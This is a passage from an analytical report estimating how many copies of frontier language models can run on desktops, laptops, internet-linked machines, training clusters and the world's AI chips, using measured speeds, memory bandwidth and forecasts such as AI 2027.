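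| Ascend 950DT | 1,152 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Several Chinese companies have each received 10,000 H200s, enough for 1,250 servers. Those servers could run 1,250 instances of V4 Pro or 625 of K3. A shortage of newer chips limits how many agents such a company can serve, but the company can still run either model.

On older chips, the speed of a single copy falls much less than the number of agents the hardware can run. Sixteen A100s, a chip from 2020, have a combined memory bandwidth of 32 terabytes per second, against 38.4 for eight H200s. Epoch AI's fitted calculation gives about 130 tokens per second for one copy of V4 Pro on the A100s, compared with 140 on the H200s. The real A100 figure would probably be lower, because the A100s are in two servers with slower links between them and someone would have to adapt the model's software to a chip it wasn't designed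 for.

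## Can a frontier model run outside a data center?

A frontier model can run outside a data center, but usually only one copy at a time, and slowly. In late 2025 and 2026, enthusiasts and researchers ran open models with one to three trillion parameters on desktop computers and ordinary servers, mostly at 10 to 30 tokens per second. That is several times as fast as people speak, but well below the 68 tokens per second of Claude Fable 5 in normal use. A laptop that reads the weights from disk generates about one token per second at best, and a large group of home computers connected over the internet would probably be even slower. A data-center server can run hundreds of copies, each as fast as the single copy on a desktop machine.

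### Desktop machines with shared memory

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 GB of memory, far too little for a frontier model. In Apple's Mac Studio and Nvidia's DGX Spark, the main processor and the GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can use all of it. The largest Mac Studio has 512 GB and a Spark has 128 GB. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second for the Mac's chip and 273 GB per second for the Spark. A single B300 has a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second.

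Memory bandwidth limits how fast these machines generate text, as it does in a data center. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, which take up 14.4 GB at 3.6 bits each, so one Mac Studio can complete at most 57 steps per second. In a benchmark that a user submitted to oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, a single copy generated 20.4 tokens per second. That is 36% of the maximum, close to the 30% that Epoch AI estimated for data-center chips.

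The Mac is weaker at reading than at writing because its GPU performs only about 26 trillion operations per second. K2.6 needs 64 billion operations per token, which allows about 400 tokens per second, but the oMLX user measured 238. At that rate, the Mac would need 34 seconds to read the 8,000-token contract from the earlier example and another 49 seconds to write the summary. A coding agent's 88,000-token request would take at least six minutes the first time, although later requests could reuse the cache.

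Adding machines provides more memory but not much more speed. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) tested four Mac Studios worth just under $40,000 with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports 21.6 tokens per second on two machines and 28.3 on four. Even this gain depended on a new feature that lets the Macs read each other's memory directly, which cut the delay in each exchange between them from 300 microseconds to under 50. At 300 microseconds each, four exchanges in each of the model's 61 layers would add 73 milliseconds to every token and limit a copy to less than 14 tokens per second.

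Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports about 25 tokens per second for the same model, at under 450 watts. It concludes that buying tokens from a service is cheaper.

Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who used four 512 GB Mac Studios that cost about $16,000 each. The model generated 14.7 tokens per second. Its weights were compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, roughly half the size of the released file. MindStudio doesn't report how much the compression reduced the model's quality. The cluster took four hours to build a web application and a cloud service took 15 minutes, but they used different models.

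Sixteen DGX Sparks have 2,048 GB of memory, enough for K3's full file. In the Nvidia forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, an owner combining two eight-machine clusters got about 15 tokens per second in real coding work. The speed fell to 8 or 9 with 64,000 tokens of text, and the owner judged the cluster too slow for coding agents. Another forum member put its power draw at just over 2,000 watts. After more tuning, the owner reported 21 tokens per second on short texts and 11 with 120,000 tokens, and began to find the cluster usable. Reading those 120,000 tokens took almost three minutes.

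By bandwidth alone, the sixteen Sparks could complete 84 steps per second. Communication between them probably accounts for much of the shortfall. In another thread, *Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.5-397B -FP8 on 8xGB10 cluster*, eight Sparks ran K2.6 at only 12 to 13 tokens per second, although together they have more than twice the bandwidth of the single Mac that reached 20. Going from four Sparks to eight raised the speed of a smaller model from 31 to 35. (All these forum figures are owners' own measurements, and none of the K3 tests counted how many copies a cluster could run at once.)

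### Weights in system memory

A computer's ordinary memory costs about $3 per gigabyte, compared with about $30 for HBM, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). At those prices, enough memory to hold the 671 GB of DeepSeek's R1 costs about $2,000 with ordinary memory and $20,000 with HBM.

The machine has two server processors, 1.15 terabytes of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 GPUs. The GPUs handle attention and the other parts of the model that every token uses. The experts stay in ordinary memory, and the server processors run them.

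The mixture-of-experts design makes this possible. The memory can deliver 1,228 GB per second. A trillion-parameter model without experts would have to read about 1,000 GB for each token at 8-bit precision, which would limit it to 1.2 tokens per second. Kimi K2 reads at most 32 GB per token, which raises the limit to 38 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues measured 22.4 tokens per second for K2 and 21.5 for R1, both at their original 8-bit precision. In each of R1's 61 layers, attention took about 350 microseconds and the experts about 450. That adds up to 49 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens per second, which is close to the measured speed. Related models scored within about a point of the official results on two knowledge tests.

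Running two copies instead of one raised the machine's total output from 21.5 to 33.6 tokens per second. Most of that gain comes from the GPUs processing one copy's attention while the main processors work on the other copy's experts. Adding more copies barely increased output. Six copies together produced only 1.61 times as much as one, or about 6 tokens per second each.

Running several copies at once on a small machine adds little to its total speed, because the copies rarely share experts. R1 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token. If the choices were random, six copies would need about 44 different experts per layer, so the machine would have to read over five times as much expert data to produce six times as many tokens. With a hundred copies, sharing would be common, but each step would use about 96% of the experts. Reading nearly the whole model takes this machine half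 a second, so each copy would write fewer than two tokens per second. Eight B300s can read the same weights about 50 times as fast, which is why large batches are practical in a data center.

A machine that keeps only part of a model in slow memory runs into the same limit. The DGX Station is a desk-side computer with one B300-generation GPU. It has 252 GB of HBM, plus 496 GB of ordinary memory that is 18 times slower. StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review* tested it with DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, which fits in HBM, and with GLM-5.2, whose 433 GB of weights were split about equally between the two kinds of memory. Going from one copy to 32 raised the smaller model's total output from 149 to 1,766 tokens per second, but raised GLM-5.2's only from 36 to 139. StorageReview set the drafter so that GLM-5.2 accepted every guess, so its real speeds would be lower.

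*DGX Station profile* (Turland, 2026) reports the only speed figure for a trillion-parameter model on this machine. An Nvidia representative told Turland that Kimi K2.5 produces 40 to 50 tokens per second across all users. Turland could not learn the test conditions.

### Weights on disk

A disk can hold a model many times larger than the computer's memory. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Li converted most of the weights to between 2 and 4 bits, which left a file of about 363 GB. Only 8 GB of weights stay in memory all the time. For each token the model picks 6 of 384 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the laptop reads the ones it doesn't already have in memory from disk. Li gives an approximate formula:

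time per token = calculation time + data read ÷ disk speed − time when the two overlap

The laptop read about 2.2 GB per token, which would take 0.7 seconds at an assumed disk speed of 3 GB per second. Reading the whole file for every token would take two minutes. Li measured 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second in complete requests. At 0.72 tokens per second, the 1,000-token summary would take 23 minutes. Loading in advance the experts that the next layer would probably need made text generation 21% faster, and the speed reached 1.11 tokens per second in tests that started with a warmed-up cache.

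Reading a long input is especially slow because its tokens collectively use most of the experts. The laptop needed more than five minutes to read 3,764 tokens. Running several copies would cause the same problem during writing, since each copy would need its own experts from a disk that is already the bottleneck. Li did not measure how much converting the model to fewer bits degraded it.

Willison (2026) mentions that others have taken the method further. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, reportedly ran on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and a model with 397 billion parameters ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

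### Machines joined over the internet

If no single machine can hold a model, several people's machines can each hold a part. Splitting every layer between them, as the chips in a server do, would be far too slow. At 50 milliseconds each, K3's exchanges alone would take almost 20 seconds per token. Internet systems therefore give each machine a block of consecutive layers. A token's intermediate result passes from one machine to the next, and only after the last has finished can the first begin on the following token. The delays add up:

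time per token = number of machines × (calculation time + transfer time + delay)

Petals, an early system of this kind, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on volunteers' machines. *Parallax* (2025) notes that Petals had no central scheduler to decide which machines should handle a request. The later system it describes was faster than Petals and produced more total output.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured how the distance between machines affects communication time. They used Petals to run a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines with one RTX 5090 each, serving 32 requests together. Sending results from one machine to another took 10 milliseconds in a data center and 58 milliseconds with the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication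 grew from 18% to 57% of the total time.

K3 would need far more machines. Its released file averages about 17 GB per layer, so a 32 GB gaming card can hold only one layer, and the whole model would need about 93 cards. At 50 milliseconds per machine, the delays alone would add 4.7 seconds per token, and the 1,000-token summary would take more than an hour. A few large machines would work much better over the internet. Four Mac Studios in four cities, running Ziskind's smaller version of K3, would lose only 0.2 seconds per token to delays, which still allows almost 5 tokens per second, not counting calculation time.

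Speculative decoding helps because it reduces the number of trips through the chain. In simulations, *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) found that a chain with speculative decoding and other improvements was 2.8 times as fast as a simple chain on a local network, and 4 times as fast with a delay of 100 milliseconds per machine. The best number of guesses also rose with the delay, from 7 to 10. But each guess adds to the data that the machines send. When Chen and colleagues served 32 requests over links of 500 megabits per second or less, speculative decoding no longer helped, and their software switched it off.

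Slow copies matter less when nobody is waiting for an answer. While one copy's token is traveling between machines, a machine can work on tokens from other copies, so total output can be reasonable even if each copy is slow. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for tasks like processing large collections of documents. On simulated home connections of 20 megabits per second, it ran the 30-billion-parameter model at 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 2 per request. Petals produced about 38 per second in total. At its rate, BloomBee would produce about 5.8 million tokens a day, or over 4 million words.

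That output costs about $7 per million tokens at the $0.56 per GPU-hour that Chen and colleagues assume, compared with Erdil's estimate of $0.27 for a model more than twice as large running on H100s in a data center. The largest Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested has 65 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published test of a trillion-parameter model running over the internet.

### Compared with one data-center server

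The table shows the measured speeds, with DeepSeek's service from early 2025 for comparison.

| Hardware | Model | One copy, tokens/s | Several copies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, weights on disk | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2 to 4 bits | 0.2–0.7 | not tested | not given |
| One 512 GB Mac Studio | Kimi K2.6, 3.6 bits | 20 | 4 copies at 9 each | $12,000–16,000 |
| Four 512 GB Mac Studios | Kimi K3, 2.3 bits | 15 | not tested | about $64,000 |
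| 16 DGX Sparks | Kimi K3, released file | 11–21 | not tested | not given |
| Two server processors, two RTX 5090s | R1, 8 bits | 21.5 | 6 copies at 6 each | not given |
| DGX Station | GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 36 | 32 copies at 4 each | about $100,000 |
| Eight H800s in DeepSeek's service | R1, 8 bits | not given | about 400 copies at 21 each | not given |

The fairest comparison is on R1, because both systems ran it at the same precision and at about 21 tokens per second per copy. Wang and colleagues' machine ran one copy, while DeepSeek averaged 51 copies per chip, or about 400 per server, even counting the servers that only read input.

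The difference in cost is smaller but still large. A Mac Studio running one copy of K2.6 costs $8 to $11 a day over four years, before electricity. Each of DeepSeek's copies of R1, which has slightly more active parameters, costs less than a dollar a day at rental prices. Running K3 on four Macs would cost about $44 a day.

Someone who needs only one copy is still better off buying the Mac than a server. StorageReview estimates that a server with eight B300s costs about as much as four DGX Stations, or roughly $400,000 at Turland's price of $100,000 per station. That server held 384 agent sessions with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which works out to about $1,000 of hardware per session, but the buyer has to pay for the whole server even to run one. Copies also run faster on the server. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists results for K3 at 50 tokens per second per user, more than twice the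 best desktop speed.

### Small models need much less

Much smaller models avoid most of these limits. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper from January, Puri (2026) estimated how much hardware someone would need for harmful campaigns such as disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took the scale of each campaign from historical cases and divided the campaign into pieces of text, audio and images. He then measured the computation needed for each kind of piece on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, and varied the assumptions to get a range of estimates for each campaign.

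One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra can cover large parts of those ranges. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

This result does not carry over to frontier models, because Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits, such a model takes up less than 15 GB and fits on one gaming card. K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters, and ten V100s, even with 32 GB each, would hold only about a fifth of its file. Puri's estimates cover the cost of generating the material, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could run the campaigns successfully. One study he cites provides some evidence that they could do parts of a campaign, since it found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

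Puri also argues that small models are catching up. Using test results for more than 5,000 open models, he found that the size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the size needed to match K3 fell at the same rate, a model with 28 billion parameters would match it after two years. But the best model in his data scored only 52%, so the trend is based on models much weaker than K3. Puri also notes that developers may have tuned some of these models to do well on the tests.

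## How many copies could run on the cluster that trained the model?

To a first approximation, the number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run depends only on the amount of training text and how long training took, not on the model's size.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Training takes about 6. The chips first process the token as they would when running the model, which takes 2, and then work backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4. For a model with N active parameters that a developer trains on D tokens in T seconds:

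total training arithmetic = 6 × N × D

arithmetic per second during training = 6 × N × D ÷ T

tokens per second when running the model = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T

The model's size, N, cancels out because a model ten times as large needs a cluster ten times as fast to train on the same data in the same time, and that cluster can run the larger model at the same total speed. During training, the cluster processes D ÷ T tokens per second. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, so the cluster can run the model at 3D ÷ T tokens per second.

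Suppose a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. That amount of text is realistic, since *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro. The formula gives 10.4 million tokens per second, enough for about 208,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Training for 200 days at the same rate would double both the tokens and the time, so the number of copies would stay the same. Training on twice as much text in the same 100 days would take twice as many chips, which could run twice as many copies.

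### Why costlier training allows more copies

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, derived the same formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Finnveden concluded that the more expensive a model is to train, the more copies of it the training cluster can run, because larger models need more training text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding about the best use of a training budget, a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of training tokens then grows in proportion to the model's size, and so does the number of copies. If a model with 100 trillion parameters took a year to train, the cluster could run it at 200 million tokens per second. For a model with ten times as many parameters, also trained in a year, the figure would be 2 billion.

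Finnveden also estimated a minimum number of copies for the first human-level AI systems. At the time, the world's GPUs and TPUs could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and Finnveden assumed that a quarter of them would train one model for a year at half their rated speed. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a model with 11 trillion parameters on 220 trillion tokens. After training, the same chips could produce 23 million tokens per second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. One line of the calculation has 16 trillion parameters, but only 11 trillion gives the stated result. Finnveden noted that many of the world's GPUs had too little memory for such a model, and that the argument fails if AI systems learn to get much more out of the same amount of text.

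Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. At 20 per active parameter, it would have used only 1 trillion, and the formula would give a count 34 times lower for the same training time. The count is high for current models because developers train models with few active parameters, which are cheaper to run, on a great deal of text.

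Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from a similar division. The Cold Takes essay assumes a human-level AI, developed around 2036, that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the training compute by the running compute gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for one year each. Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's central estimates would give a higher count.

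In the 100-day example, the computing power used for training could run only about 57,000 copies for a year, over 5,000 times fewer than in Karnofsky's estimate. The difference arises because Karnofsky's AI needs 100,000 times as much computing power to train as V4 Pro, but only 20 times as much to run. Training V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and running one copy at 50 tokens per second takes about 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. To match Karnofsky's ratio of training to running compute at that speed, a developer would have to train on about 170 quadrillion tokens. An AI that learned very inefficiently from long tasks might need that much training, but current open models are trained on far less.

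Amodei expects clusters of the size projected for about 2027 to run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed. For a model trained in 100 days, the training cluster could run a million copies at 50 tokens per second each if the model had been trained on 144 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as V4 Pro.

### Testing the formula on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 allows a direct test because DeepSeek trained and served the model on the same type of chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives 56 days for the run. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 9.2 million tokens per second for the cluster, or about 4,480 per chip.

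The table compares this with the performance of H800s in DeepSeek's own service. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the rates for reading and writing. The last two rows are based on the day of traffic data that DeepSeek published.

| DeepSeek's H800s | Tokens per second per chip | Share of the formula's 4,480 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new input | 4,026 | 90% |
| Writing output | 1,850 | 41% |
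| Whole service, new input and output | 2,770 | 62% |
| Whole service, output only | 1,070 | 24% |

The formula is almost right for reading, because the chips process many tokens of a text in parallel, as they do in training. Writing is less than half as fast because it depends on memory bandwidth. The formula also doesn't distinguish reading from writing, but a copy has to do both, and reading took up a large share of DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek averaged 51 copies per chip for ordinary conversations in early 2025. At that rate, the training cluster could have run about 104,000 copies at 21 tokens per second, about a quarter of the 437,000 that the formula gives for that speed.

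Software has improved since then. LMSYS got 2,790 output tokens per second from each H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H800. That rate is 62% of the formula's figure, but it excludes the chips needed to read the input.

The gap is much wider when each copy has to be fast. The formula treats total output as fixed, so it implies that doubling each copy's speed halves the number of copies. In practice, total output also falls as each copy gets faster. SemiAnalysis tested R1, which has the same design as V3, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 50 tokens per second per user, an H200 processed 982 tokens per second, counting input and output, compared with a maximum of 2,965 at any speed. An H100 processed 74 tokens per second at 50 per user, compared with a maximum of 1,376.

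Only one token in nine was output, so these rates come to about two copies per H200, or one copy for every six H100s. A cluster of 2,048 chips would run about 4,500 copies with H200s or 340 with H100s, while the formula gives 184,000. The H100 result probably reflects poorly tuned software more than the chip itself, since 50 tokens per second was close to the most the H100s could reach in these tests. But a developer who insists on fast copies can lose far more than three quarters of the theoretical count.

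### Long texts and reinforcement learning

Long texts reduce the count further. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek spread each instance over 144 chips to generate text, which leaves at most 67 GB per chip after the weights and a 10% reserve. At 50 tokens per second, the formula gives 90 copies per chip, so each copy would have room for about 10,600 tokens. A coding agent with 88,000 tokens of text needs 6.2 GB of cache, so only about 11 fit on a chip, an eighth of the formula's count.

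Attention also takes more arithmetic per token on long texts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, of which the weights account for 222 billion and attention for most of the rest. This hardly affects the formula when the copies work with texts of about that length, because attention adds about the same share to training and running. But at 88,000 tokens, attention takes several times as much arithmetic as the weights. V4 was designed to reduce both problems, with a smaller cache and attention that takes less arithmetic.

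Reinforcement learning makes it harder to choose the right numbers for the formula. In this stage, the model writes attempts at a task, software grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Each token takes 2 operations per active parameter to write and another 6 if the developer trains on it. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean estimates that the stages after the main training run would use 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026 and 90% in early 2027.

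Suppose the developer in the 100-day example spends another 150 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips. Using the original 30 trillion tokens with all 250 days would give an estimate of 4.2 million tokens per second, which is much too low because the cluster is as fast as before. The tokens and the time must come from the same stage, preferably the main run, which uses the chips more evenly. Reinforcement learning already involves running many copies on the cluster, so a developer has the necessary software long before training ends.

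### The argument over a compute overhang

AI Impacts uses "compute overhang" to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. A forum user called devrandom argued in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) that language models make such an overhang nearly certain. Devrandom's example was Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with this model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens per second each, so the cluster could run about 1.2 million copies. Devrandom expected a similar ratio for human-level AI, which would let its training cluster run about a million copies on the day training ended.

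That count is high because the model was small for the cluster. By the formula, a cluster producing 48 million tokens per second could train a model on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 11 days. At the same efficiency, the cluster could run only about 200,000 copies of the roughly 400-billion-parameter model Meta was also training at the time.

One commenter on the post objected that the cluster would run out of memory long before it ran out of computing power. If each copy of a model with 100 trillion parameters needed a cache only 1% the size of the weights, the caches for a million copies would fill around 10 million GPUs. Another participant replied that a larger model also needs more GPUs for training, so the ratio should hold. The commenter answered that training doesn't need a separate cache for every copy. Another reply cited the prices of commercial services, which suggested that writing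 a token costs only 3 to 10 times as much as reading one.

DeepSeek's figures support either side, depending on the length of the text. For V3, a cache of 8,000 tokens is less than 0.1% the size of the weights, and an H800 reads only 2.2 times as fast as it writes, so memory is only a minor constraint. At 88,000 tokens, the cache is about 1% the size of the weights, as the commenter assumed, and memory becomes the limiting factor.

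| Change to the simple estimate | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|
| Copies read as well as write, and writing is inefficient | Lowers it to about a quarter (DeepSeek's service) |
| Texts of 88,000 tokens | Lowers it to an eighth or less (V3) |
| Faster copies | Lowers it more than proportionally |
| Models that learn as much from less text | Lowers it in proportion to D |
| Speculative decoding, if not already in use | Raises it by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on short requests |
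| Weights at 4 bits | Raises it by saving memory and bandwidth |
| Replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it | Raises it roughly in proportion to the reduction in size |

Rounding weights to 4 bits doesn't necessarily make a model run faster. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, existing hardware multiplies V4's 4-bit weights by 8-bit intermediate results no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers.

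Ryan Greenblatt (2024) raises a different objection in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. If the first AI systems to match top experts do so by writing very long chains of reasoning, it will take many copies to do the work of one expert. Greenblatt's rough calculation gives the equivalent of 20,000 people at first, rather than the tens or hundreds of millions in earlier estimates, though efficiency gains could raise this to a million within about a year.

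### AI 2027's forecast

Dean started from the chips instead of the training run. The forecast uses a hypothetical 2027 chip with 60 times the area of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, all of them active, and its weights take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits. Dean treats this as the equivalent of a larger mixture-of-experts model. The weights and a reserve of 1.8 terabytes leave 11 terabytes on each chip for caches, which Dean calculates is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each.

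If each of 1,000 chips runs one instance serving 440 copies, the chips run 440,000 copies in total. Each step reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches, so a copy produces 45 tokens per second. If each instance instead used ten chips and served only ten copies, a step would read 5.3 terabytes at ten times the bandwidth, and the 1,000 chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The copies would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. In the forecast for early 2027, the company has 4,000 such chips for automating its research and chooses a setup between these two, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

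The slower option is too optimistic because Dean considers only memory and bandwidth, not arithmetic. Running 440 copies at 45 tokens per second takes about 396 quadrillion operations per second. That is the chip's full rated speed at 4 bits, equal to 100 H100s, and it leaves no capacity for attention or for reading input. At the 65% of rated speed that Epoch AI estimated for real chips, each copy would manage at most 29 tokens per second.

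The forecast's own training run supports the same conclusion. Dean expects training the model to take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and about a year on roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. This implies about 330 trillion training tokens, so the formula estimates that the training cluster could produce 33 million tokens per second when running the model. Dean's 1,000 chips, which total 100,000 H100-equivalents, would produce 20 million tokens per second. That is about eleven times as much per H100-equivalent. Most of the difference comes from assuming 4-bit arithmetic at full speed for running the model and 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of full speed for training it.

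A rack of 72 GB300s is close in memory and bandwidth to the chip in the forecast, though no single chip like that exists in late 2026.

| | Forecast chip for 2027 | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 17.8 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 720 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second | 395 quadrillion | 1,080 quadrillion |
| Number | 4,000 for research in early 2027 | about 21,000 sold by the end of 2025 |

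A thousand GB300 racks could hold Dean's 440,000 copies but would run them more slowly. With Epoch AI's corrections for bandwidth and delays, each copy would produce about 10 tokens per second. Much of the time would go to reading each copy's 25 GB cache, which is far larger than the caches of current models. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 0.5 GB of cache for 20,000 tokens. With caches that small, each copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model would produce about 28 tokens per second.

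Current models also need far less computing power than Dean assumed. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about 1% of the forecast model's. In the AA-AgentPerf test, one GB300 rack served about 4,100 agents with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, probably at 30 tokens per second, so 1,000 racks could serve about 4.1 million. The forecast was roughly right about the hardware but assumed a much larger model, so its count was about one-ninth of what current racks could serve. The agents in the test are less capable than the AI researchers in the scenario, and nobody knows how many active parameters those researchers would need.

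The fast option leaves 0.74 milliseconds for each token, or 3 microseconds for each of the model's 250 layers. GPUs with standard software cannot do this, because setting up a single exchange between chips takes longer than that. Dean assumed that communication would not be a bottleneck. Cerebras's wafers might come close if the company's extrapolation for models of this size holds.

### Hardware beyond the training cluster

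A large developer has more chips than those in the training cluster, because it also has to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use similar amounts of computing power for training models and for running them. Developers can often reduce one amount by increasing the other. For example, training a smaller model on more text takes more computing power at first but reduces the amount needed for every later token.

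Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing power to train a model and 100 to run it, and that ten times as much training would cut the computing power needed to run it to a tenth with no loss of quality. The developer could then use 10 units for each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. The same reasoning applies in reverse if training uses most of the computing power. An equal split is best when ten times as much training cuts the computing power needed for running tenfold. If it cut that amount a hundredfold, the best split would be two thirds for training and one third for running. One side should use more than ten times as much as the other only if the tradeoff is extremely lopsided, and Epoch AI found no evidence of that.

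The available figures are consistent with a roughly even split of computing power between training and serving customers. In early 2024, OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens per day, or 36 trillion per year. Epoch AI compared this with a training set of around 10 trillion tokens. Processing a token in training takes three times as much computation as generating one, so the training set was equivalent to 30 trillion generated tokens. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its computing power for training in 2024 and 33% for serving customers.

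If a developer splits its hardware evenly between training and serving customers, then once training ends it could stop serving customers and run about twice as many copies as the training cluster alone can hold. The number of copies also rises over time, because as more people use AI, it makes more sense to train smaller models on more text. For a fixed training time, the number of copies grows with the amount of text.

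Epoch AI is mainly unsure whether developers will run out of ways to use more compute in training so that inference needs less. If they do, they would have to meet growing demand with more inference chips, which could eventually outnumber training chips many times over. An estimate based on the training cluster would then miss most of the copies a developer could run.

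## How many copies could the world's AI chips run?

Racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300 generations) sold by the end of 2025 could run between 14 million and 570 million copies of a trillion-parameter model, each writing 35 tokens per second. Those racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because copies that work with long texts need far more hardware. Uncertainty about the number of chips adds much less to the range.

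### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, roughly $23 billion of B300 sales at about $43,000 each gives an estimate of 541,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000 to allow for errors in the inputs.

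Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI had calculated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its estimate was slightly too high for the older generation and about 15% too low for the newer one, so Epoch AI may have assigned some revenue to the wrong chips.

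The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Google's estimated payments by an estimated price per chip. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it relies on one company disclosure and what it knows about Amazon's largest data centers. Most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the estimate.

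Epoch AI converts different chips to H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a Google TPU v7 as 2.3, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the data for Nvidia ended in October 2025. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, and whole data centers typically draw about twice as much as their chips. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave roughly 20 million for all chips sold by the end of 2025. (The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence. Many older and smaller chips count for less than one H100, and Blackwell chips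 count for more.)

By mid-2026 the total was probably about 33 million. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's January data sum to 12.6 million by mid-2025, and Epoch AI later found that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. An estimate based on sales gives nearly the same total. If companies bought 2.5 times as much capacity in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, they added about 14 million to the 20 million already sold.

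### What the total leaves out

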